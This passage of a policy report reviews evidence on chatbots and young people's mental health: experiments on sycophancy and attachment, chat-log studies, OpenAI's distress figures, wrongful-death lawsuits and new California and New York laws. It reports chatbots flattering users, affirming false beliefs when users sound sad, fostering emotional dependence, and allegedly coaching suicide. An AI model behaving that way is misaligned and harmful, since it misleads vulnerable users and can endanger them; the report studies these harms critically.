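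The dispute over parental alerts shows what legal powers would add. Common Sense Media spent weeks trying to work out from the outside what triggers an alert, and learned of the three-hour delay only when it showed OpenAI a draft. A government auditor could require the company to explain how the feature works and hand over its own test results. The auditor could then check whether the product works as the company told parents it would, without first deciding what an ideal chatbot would say to a suicidal teenager.

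## Controlled experiments on flattery, dependence and benefit

Figueroa claims that agreeable chatbots mislead their users and that the way companies design chatbots makes people dependent. Surveys cannot settle these causal claims, because heavy users differ from light users in many other ways. Scripted tests cannot settle them either, because they record only what a chatbot writes. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to chatbots at random, so any later difference between the groups is due to the chatbot or to chance.

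Several large controlled experiments have appeared since early 2025. They support her claim about misleading users fairly well, but her claim about dependence only in part. The experiments relevant to her claims all recruited adults.

### Friendly chatbots and wrong answers

Figueroa writes that, according to recent research, agreeable and flattering chatbots are more likely to give inaccurate answers or affirm false beliefs. Her wording resembles the University of Oxford's April announcement, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), so she probably means the study it describes. In that study, published in Nature as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations with people to sound warmer while keeping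 the content, and trained each model on the rewritten conversations. Then they asked the original and warm models the same questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and questions, since the average increase was below 10 points on every task. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to about 11 when the user stated a mistaken belief along with the question. In one example, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

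The result for sadness is the most relevant here because the RAND surveys asked about sadness. They also asked about anger, which made no clear difference to the gap. The researchers retrained three of the models on cold, terse replies as well, and these models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, so retraining alone is unlikely to have caused the extra mistakes.

The experiment involved no users, and its questions had checkable answers, unlike a question about whether to forgive a friend. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so the study provides no evidence that warmth makes a chatbot more likely to help with something dangerous.

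### Flattery in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) examined advice on personal conflicts. The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

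The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, whose average age was 38. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they described a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how approving replies changed people's ratings relative to disapproving ones.

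| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The live conversation was the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects. Willingness to make amends fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval.

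These figures may overstate the harm that flattery does. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often read a neutral reply as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical chatbot persuading people to apologize, rather than the flattering one discouraging them. A later experiment with 1,099 people, which compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, gives this explanation some support. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than users of the neutral one.

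That experiment is part of a larger project that members of both teams ran together. For the project's main study, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks.

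People usually prefer to take a personal problem to a friend or relative rather than a chatbot. A flattering chatbot reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with a neutral one. It also slightly reduced people's satisfaction with their real social lives, from 5.70 to 5.51 out of 7. Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the flattering chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery made no difference.

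Over three weeks, the flattered group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, so flattery did not replace human company. It seems to have worked by making users compare the chatbot with the people around them. Flattered users came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by those people, and the smaller this gap was, the less satisfied they tended to be with their social lives. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so flattery may matter less in ordinary use.

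The effects were no stronger among people with weak social networks. That fits Figueroa's view that the problem is broad better than McBain's view that a small group is at high risk. But the study could detect only small changes shared by many people and could not have measured rare, severe harm.

### Attachment and loneliness

Cheng and colleagues put "dependence" in their title, but they measured how likely people said they were, after one session, to use the chatbot again. Flattery raised that likelihood by 13%. Dependence in Figueroa's sense takes longer to develop, and the studies that followed people for weeks found mixed results.

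Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to conversations about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. None of the assigned conditions significantly affected loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

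People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever group they were in. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this does not establish cause and effect, and neither do the surveys' links between chatbot use and loneliness. The same problem affects *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. Everyone in the study by Fang and colleagues used a chatbot, so the study also cannot show whether using one at all makes people lonelier.

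In a smaller trial that did include people without a chatbot, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 people to either talk to an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. With so few participants, the trial could have missed effects as small as those of flattery. But if three weeks with a companion commonly produced strong dependence, the trial would probably have shown some sign of it.

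The best evidence for Figueroa's claim comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which varied how much a chatbot acted like a friend to its user. The researchers used Llama, a model whose internals can be inspected, and found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking talk, such as joking, claiming to have feelings or showing a personal interest in the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they could make the chatbot friendlier or more distant in measured steps. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five versions and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

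| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Feeling connected to and understood by the chatbot | 10.3 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Reliance on the chatbot and its advice | 2.7 points higher |
| Helpfulness of the conversations | No clear difference |

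So the design increased attachment without giving users more practical help. The friendlier versions also lost some of their appeal. People found them 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who came to like their chatbot less but were sadder when conversations ended, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependence. They found it in 23% of participants. They estimate that a relationship-seeking chatbot produces one extra case for every 23 users, or one for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional matters.

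The evidence for calling these cases dependence is weak, because the classification relies on people's own ratings and sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they knew they were about to lose the chatbot. Four weeks of relationship-seeking talk made no measurable difference to loneliness, social connection, anxiety or depression. Attachment was strongest at a moderate setting, and the most effusive version put some people off. By the team's measurements, typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

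### Two weeks without AI

If chatbots replace human contact, people who stop using them should socialize more. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, which followed 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Between May and July 2026, they paid participants to give up AI assistants for 14 days, or for one day in the control group. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked whether anyone had used ChatGPT on another device.

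The people who went two weeks without AI became less lonely than the control group, by a tenth of a standard deviation. They saw more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood and general well-being did not change. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment, when they could use AI again.

This is the closest any experiment has come to Figueroa's worry that chatbots displace people, but these participants mostly did not use ChatGPT for emotional support. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations were relationships and personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Even a chatbot that never flatters could reduce that kind of contact by giving quick answers.

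The result needs to be replicated before lawmakers rely on it. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. The effect was barely statistically significant. About 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the other group, although Zhao and colleagues found similar results when they adjusted for this. Some of the benefit may also have come from spending less time on a screen, an explanation mentioned in 9% of the written answers.

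### Evidence that chatbots help

The best-known trial of a generative AI chatbot designed for mental health tested Therabot. Researchers at Dartmouth College developed it and trained it on simulated cognitive behavioural therapy sessions written by a team that included a psychiatrist and a psychologist. The trial enrolled 210 adults with clinically significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating, and 106 of them received Therabot, with prompts to use it every day for four weeks (Psychiatric News, 2025). The control group had to wait for access, according to the technology site New Atlas.

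In the RAND interview, McBain cited Therabot as a purpose-built chatbot that had shown some benefit. A comparison with people on a waiting list can't separate the effect of the therapy itself from the effects of daily attention and the expectation of getting better. But it can show whether the chatbot helps more than no treatment, which is the real alternative for many young people. Therabot would probably meet the standard McBain proposed for products sold as mental health aids.

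The trial's design makes clear why McBain does not extend such results to general-purpose chatbots. Therabot's developers trained it to deliver one established treatment, and the trial gave it to people with the conditions that treatment is for. ChatGPT's developers trained it to do almost anything, and a teenager who uses it may get advice on breathing exercises one evening and sympathy for her complaints about her friends the next. Nobody checks her symptoms first or prompts her to come back tomorrow for the next exercise. Evidence that a treatment works when Therabot delivers it therefore doesn't show that other chatbots deliver that treatment.

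Trials of general-purpose chatbots have been less encouraging. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had received advice said they had followed it. Their well-being was no better than the control group's.

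The month-long study by Kirk and colleagues had a similar result. Participants assigned to discuss emotional and personal topics ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed British politics (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). The researchers suspect that the emotional group more likely missed a benefit than suffered direct harm, because a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once fared about as well.

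Participants in both studies came from the general population, and people who feel reasonably well have little room to improve, so neither study shows that ChatGPT cannot help a depressed person. A fair comparison would require repeating the Therabot trial with ChatGPT, using participants who have the same symptoms.

Luettgau and colleagues also estimated how often ordinary people's conversations go wrong, which scripted tests cannot do. They had software screen GPT-4o's messages and replace any that looked harmful, then reviewed the flagged ones by hand. Without the filter, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Instructing the model to be careful did not reduce the rate. The figure covers a single conversation with a 2024 model, and no participant was in crisis, so it is weak evidence about the risk to a suicidal teenager who talks to a chatbot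 every night. But most participants said they followed the advice, so even uncommon errors matter.

### From adults to teenagers

No experiments have yet examined flattery or attachment in people under 18. Trials of chatbots as treatment have included adolescents, and pooled results for adolescents and young adults show small to moderate reductions in distress. These averages combine different products and ages, so a parent cannot tell from them whether ChatGPT will help a 14-year-old.

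Some of the adult evidence applies directly to teenagers. A model trained to be warm that agrees with an adult's false belief will also agree with a teenager's, unless the company has given younger users a different version. The bias toward the user in the Reddit disputes is also a property of the models. It is less certain that teenagers react to such answers as adults do. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery had much the same effect across demographic groups, which is some reason to expect it to work on a 16-year-old too. The effect could well be larger, because a 16-year-old has had less practice at making up after a quarrel.

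The findings on loneliness are harder to apply to teenagers. An adult who works alone may lose much of the day's conversation by asking ChatGPT instead of a colleague, while most teenagers see dozens of people at school regardless of how they use their phones. But Figueroa's interviewees were afraid of becoming dependent, and attachments may form more easily at their age. The adult experiments are a better guide for the half of RAND's users who are 18 to 21, although samples with an average age near 40 include few people that young.

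Researchers have good reason not to give children a chatbot they expect to be misleading. Taking a chatbot away raises fewer ethical problems. With parents' consent, a school could ask some pupils to go without AI for two weeks and others for a day, then compare how often the two groups talked to their parents and friends.

### Which design rules have been tested

A rule to reduce flattery has the most support. Flattery distorts people's judgement of their own conduct and slightly lowers their satisfaction with other people. Regulators could measure it quickly with disputes like the Reddit posts, and could also check whether a chatbot's accuracy drops when the user sounds sad. Cheng and colleagues recommend such audits before a model's release. They doubt that the market will solve the problem, because participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering chatbot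 more.

Letting users choose a chatbot's style would probably not help much. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those participants said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, not that its advice was more useful.

Limiting chatbots' claims of feelings and friendship, as OpenAI has promised to do in ChatGPT for Teens, also has reasonable support. Kirk and colleagues found that this reduced attachment without making the chatbot less helpful. A rule about tone alone would be less useful. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering content affected people's judgement of a dispute equally in a friendly or machine-like style, so a company could comply by making its chatbot sound colder while still telling users they were right.

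The experiments give little reason to expect much from disclosure, the first of Whyte's demands. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that a person had written it. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less, but it swayed them just as much. Preventing chatbots from remembering earlier conversations also seems unlikely to reduce attachment much, since memory had little effect on attachment in the study by Kirk and colleagues.

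None of these experiments tested Figueroa's proposal that chatbots should encourage users to turn to other people. Zhao and colleagues recommend that designers support human contact, but they tested only taking AI away. Encouragement may work, or teenagers may learn to skip over it once they have seen it many times. A boy who has just written that he cannot talk to his father might take it as a rebuff. Figueroa's proposal that chatbots should sound less certain about social advice also lacks a direct test. A company could test both proposals by changing the replies for a random half of its users and asking everyone a month later whom they had talked to about their problems.

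## What chat logs, company figures and lawsuits show

Surveys rely on what young people remember and are willing to report, while tests and experiments mostly use conversations researchers arranged. Records of what people type to chatbots on their own avoid both problems, but companies keep nearly all of them private. The public evidence comes mainly from a large collection of chat logs, percentages OpenAI has published about its users, and lawsuits over individual deaths.

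### Two counts of the same conversations

In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (August 2026), McBain, Zhang and colleagues analysed 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection called WildChat-4.8M. A language model scored each conversation from 0 to 2 on four points: how central mental health was, how far the user was looking for help, how much the conversation used the language of diagnosis and treatment, and how severe any distress was.

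The team then counted mental health conversations using two definitions. The narrow definition required a real, identifiable person who was explicitly asking for help with a psychological problem, and 1,317 conversations (0.21%) met it. The broad definition covered any conversation that touched on mental health, even a student's essay on depression or a short story about grief, and 30,394 conversations (4.90%) met it, 23 times as many.

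McBain and colleagues wanted to explain why published figures on this subject differ so much. OpenAI had estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, while Common Sense Media had reported that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions. The definition also matters in law, because if Congress imposed special duties on "mental health conversations" without defining them, a company's count of the conversations covered could differ from a regulator's by a factor of 23.

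To check the classifier, two researchers labelled 370 randomly chosen conversations as related to mental health or not, and a third settled their 22 disagreements. The classifier identified 87% of the conversations the researchers had labelled as related (its sensitivity) and correctly excluded 95% of the others (its specificity).

These accuracy figures make the broad estimate less certain than its published range of 4.84% to 4.95% suggests. A classifier with 95% specificity wrongly flags about 5% of unrelated conversations, which is roughly the share of all conversations that this one flagged. The figures also imply that about one in ten of the 370 conversations was related to mental health, twice the rate in the full collection, and the article does not explain the difference. The true share under a broad definition could therefore be well above or below 4.90%. The two definitions should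 still produce different shares, because one is much stricter.

The narrow figure of 0.21% is also consistent with the survey finding that 19.2% of young people had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, because the survey counted people and the log study counted conversations. At 0.21%, about one conversation in 470 is a request for psychological help. Someone who talks to ChatGPT ten times a week and asks for such help about once a year would match that rate and would answer yes to the survey.

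The study cannot show how teenagers use chatbots because, although its abstract describes it as a study of adolescents, the team did not analyze any age group separately. The people in a public collection of chat logs are also not a representative sample of ChatGPT's users, and people with something very private to discuss may be especially unlikely to appear in one.

### A different safeguard for each kind of conversation

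McBain and colleagues recommend that future reports divide these conversations into three tiers, each with its own safeguards. The examples in this table are invented.

| Tier | Example | What the chatbot or its maker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis or high risk | A boy writes that he plans to kill himself tonight | Reliable detection and a way to escalate the case |
| Clinically framed | A girl asks whether her panic attacks need treatment | Checks that answers are accurate, clinically appropriate and refer users to care when needed |
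| Everyday emotional or interpersonal | A boy asks why his friends left him out | Attention to emotional dependence and to what suits the user's age |

The tiers help explain why the commentators ask for different rules. McBain wants human review for crises, Whyte's proposed ban on diagnosis by software mostly concerns clinical questions, and Figueroa worries about everyday emotional talk. A single safety score would be hard to interpret because a company could do well on one tier and badly on another. The team did not publish the number of conversations in each tier, which would have shown how much chatbot use each proposal would affect. It also did not test whether this kind of monitoring improves anyone's health.

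A chatbot would have to decide which tier applies during the conversation, and the right tier can change. A boy who starts by complaining about his friends may mention an hour later that nobody would miss him. In 2026 OpenAI worked on recognising danger that builds up over a conversation, which it calls "a difficult, long-term challenge" because the signs can be subtle and spread across many messages.

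### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI can see far more conversations than any outside researcher. The latest shares it appears to have published are in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in February. The last column of the table multiplies the 2025 shares by that number.

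| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |

For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The share of messages is still lower, probably because someone who mentions suicide may also send many messages about other things in the same week.

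These shares are small, but they apply to a very large number of users. When OpenAI published them, the technology newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.07% of the 800 million weekly users at the time was 560,000 people. The share of messages can also be misleading, since 0.05% of a billion messages is 500,000.

The estimates are rough, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows in the table cannot be added together. The figures also cover users of all ages around the world, so they do not show how many American teenagers tell ChatGPT that they are thinking about suicide.

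They also do not show that ChatGPT harmed these people. Many were probably in distress before they opened it, and some may have received good advice. OpenAI has not published how often ChatGPT answered them badly. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but did not publish the rate before or after. A 65% cut could be a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If the same percentages applied to people, about 47,000 of the 1.35 million would still receive a bad reply each week in the first case, and about 4,700 in the second.

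The company did publish scores from its own tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. These tests were built to expose faults, so the scores don't describe ordinary use. They also depend on what counts as a good reply, and the clinicians who judged the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If the law required companies to report actual failure rates, using definitions that an independent auditor had checked, those rates would be more informative than either the scores or the 65%.

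### False alarms and human review

McBain has proposed that software flag dangerous conversations for an employee to review. But such conversations are rare, so even a fairly accurate detector will mostly flag conversations that aren't dangerous.

Suppose a company runs a detector with 87% sensitivity and 95% specificity on a million conversations, of which 0.21%, or 2,100, are true cases.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
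|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,827 | 273 | 2,100 |
| Other conversations | 49,895 | 948,005 | 997,900 |
| Total | 51,722 | 948,278 | 1,000,000 |

The detector catches about 1,830 of the true cases and wrongly flags about 49,900 other conversations, so only about 3.5% of its flags are correct. In the RAND team's check of 370 conversations, 67% of the flags were correct because about one in ten of those conversations was related to mental health.

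This is only an illustration. Its accuracy figures come from the RAND classifier, and the team measured them for the broad label "mental health related", not for the narrow definition behind the 0.21% or for crises. A detector built to recognise suicidal intent might do much better, but with the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 99.8% for even half of its flags to be right. OpenAI describes the same trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where an accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

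If an employee spent five minutes on each flag, the 51,722 flags would take about 4,300 hours to review. If each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had just one conversation a week, OpenAI would need nearly 100,000 full-time reviewers. They would spend most of their time reading private conversations flagged by mistake, and they would never see 13% of the true cases.

Human review could work on a smaller scale if a company limited it to accounts that probably belong to minors, or sent only the most alarming flags to a person. The company could also match its response to the strength of the evidence. Showing the 988 number to a boy who doesn't need it does little harm, so a chatbot can do that on weak evidence. A mistaken call to his parents could do more harm, so it should require much stronger evidence. That may be partly why OpenAI limits when it alerts parents, although a high threshold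 means missing more real emergencies.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, are suing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that ChatGPT caused his death. According to a case summary in MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, they claim that OpenAI designed the product defectively and failed to warn of its dangers. They are suing for negligence and strict liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless.

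Fortune (2026) reported that the family accuses ChatGPT of acting as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that its products were responsible for his death and says it is working with mental health professionals to strengthen ChatGPT's protections. In its February statement, it asked people to reserve judgement on this group of cases because the first court filings often omit many of the circumstances.

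At the end of January 2026, a judge ordered the Raine case and similar cases to proceed together and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

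The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' motion, which describes eight of the cases. Five of the eight involve the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three of the five were adults, so a law that protected only minors would not have covered them.

The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced new cases against OpenAI in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and expects them to join the coordinated proceeding. In November, a North Carolina couple's case against Google reached a federal court in California. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports their allegation that Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school-issued Chromebook, drew her into a "life-threatening obsession" and coached her in planning suicide. None of these cases appears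 to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming, especially to parents, that its products were safe. The states also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent, which is close to Figueroa's argument. A state may find it easier to prove that a company made misleading promises than that a chatbot caused a particular death.

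### What a single death can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. If a court sees a genuine transcript in which a chatbot helps a teenager plan his suicide, the company can no longer claim that its safeguards always work. It will also find it harder to call the next such case unforeseeable. This matters for Nonnecke's proposed duty of care, which covers only foreseeable harm.

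The cases are very weak evidence of how often this happens. There are only a few dozen lawsuits and 900 million weekly users, but that doesn't show that such deaths are rare, because nobody knows how many never led to a lawsuit. Parents may not know that their child was confiding in a chatbot, and in the second RAND survey 63% of users had told nobody. Lawyers also choose the cases with the most shocking transcripts, so the conversations that reach court are not typical even of those that went wrong.

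It is also hard to show what caused a death. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent while using ChatGPT. Some of them will die by suicide regardless of what ChatGPT writes, and their families may find the conversations afterwards. Such deaths would occur even if ChatGPT prevented more suicides than it caused. But a chatbot could also make a lonely teenager's life worse over many months without writing anything that looks dangerous in court.

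A jury may eventually decide whether ChatGPT more likely than not contributed to Adam Raine's death. That finding would rest on evidence about his life and would not apply to other users. But the lawsuits could produce evidence that researchers cannot get otherwise. Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so the plaintiffs may learn whether OpenAI's systems detected the danger in these conversations and what the company did about it.

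### Character.AI and its limits on minors

The first prominent lawsuit over a teenager's death came in October 2024, when Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had recently rehired the founders. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, she blamed long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families then brought similar cases.

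In 2025 the court declined to dismiss Garcia's claims of negligence and product liability, according to a summary of the case by SoftwareSeni, a software company. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not confirm her account.

No trial tested the families' claims, because Character.AI and Google settled. Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026) reports that on 6 January 2026 the parties to a related case in Texas told the court they had reached a settlement that would probably resolve the similar cases too. Lawyers for the families and for Character.AI declined to comment to Fortune. A settlement leaves open whether the chatbots contributed to the deaths, though it may be the best outcome for a grieving family.

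In October 2025, amid lawsuits and pressure from regulators, Character.AI had already announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its competitors' measures. They were much stricter than anything in ChatGPT for Teens. The restriction's effect depended on the company knowing who was under 18, and a teenager shut out of Character.AI could go to another companion chatbot.

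Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected after it emerged that the company's sale included users' private conversations. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the sale covered chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data included risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to flagged users. The states said a buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data.

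The risk scores complicate the case for having companies monitor conversations for signs of danger. Monitoring requires a company to create records of which users seem most troubled, and a later owner may want to use them for another purpose. If lawmakers required human review, they would also need to limit how long a company could keep such records and whether it could sell them.

On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition the winning bidder for its platform, at more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that the buyer will not receive accounts of users under 18 or the associated data. That should protect children who gave their real age, but a 14-year-old who registered as an adult may still have his conversations sold with the adults' accounts. The court planned to consider the sale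 on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete it at the end of the month.

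## What laws and bills require, and whether such rules work

State legislatures have moved faster on chatbots than Congress. JCOTS, Virginia's technology commission, counted about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, of which 16 had become law by the end of July. In September and October, California and New York enacted two of the most comprehensive laws so far.

These rules are so new that the evidence on them is mostly indirect. In August JCOTS wrote that legislators had to weigh the risks of doing nothing against those of "untested policy solutions". Surveys, chatbot tests and experiments can show whether a rule addresses a real fault, but not what happens once companies have to obey it.

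### Crisis protocols and reminders

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has been a model for bills in at least seven other states. Operators of companion chatbots must maintain a crisis protocol and publish its details. They must also tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill.

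McBain told the RAND podcast in March that he could not tell whether ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini counted as companion chatbots, since the law does not name them. If they are exempt, the law misses most of the use he is concerned about. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives humanlike responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. That test depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how its maker markets it, and ChatGPT can do all of this. The law excludes chatbots "used only for" customer service, technical assistance and similar purposes, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Calif Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, but people use ChatGPT for more than that.

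The law therefore probably covers ChatGPT, though a court could disagree. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after industry representatives obtained exemptions, and JCOTS reports concern that these could exclude mainstream chatbots from the law. New York's new law is clearer. It covers any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). A customer service chatbot is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics.

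McBain also doubted that the reminders would do much. A reminder that appears after three hours of continuous use won't reach a girl who asks two questions about a quarrel and closes the app. Heavy users will see it but may dismiss it unread. Ambrose compared the reminders to cookie banners, which most people click away, in an August report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. The experiments on flattery also gave little reason to think that disclosure would have much effect. The best argument for keeping reminders is that they cost companies very little and barely inconvenience users.

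The case for crisis protocols is much stronger. Several tests in 2026 found that chatbots recognised distress but did not refer users to help, a fault that companies can correct. Even Ambrose, who opposes most of the other rules, supports referring children with suicidal thoughts to crisis services. SB 243's weakness is that it sets no standard for how often a protocol must work. If a chatbot gives the 988 number in three out of four crises, its operator has a protocol, but it is unclear whether the failure in the fourth breaks the law.

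From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. The figure will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that the chatbot got better at recognising danger, that more users were in distress, or that it had more users. The count also leaves out crises the chatbot missed and doesn't show whether anyone called the crisis line.

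California has already passed a successor, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The bill passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September with 12 other child safety bills, according to Lecher's (2026) *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The law applies to users under 18.

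Under Adam's Law, an operator that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must also alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lets operators choose, although Lecher writes that they will have to alert parents. The direct connection is close to what Figueroa wanted.

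Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. But the law deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors without setting a later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the old break reminders and limits on sexual content for minors seem to lapse six months before their replacements start. The general crisis protocol remains in force throughout.

### Limits on AI therapy

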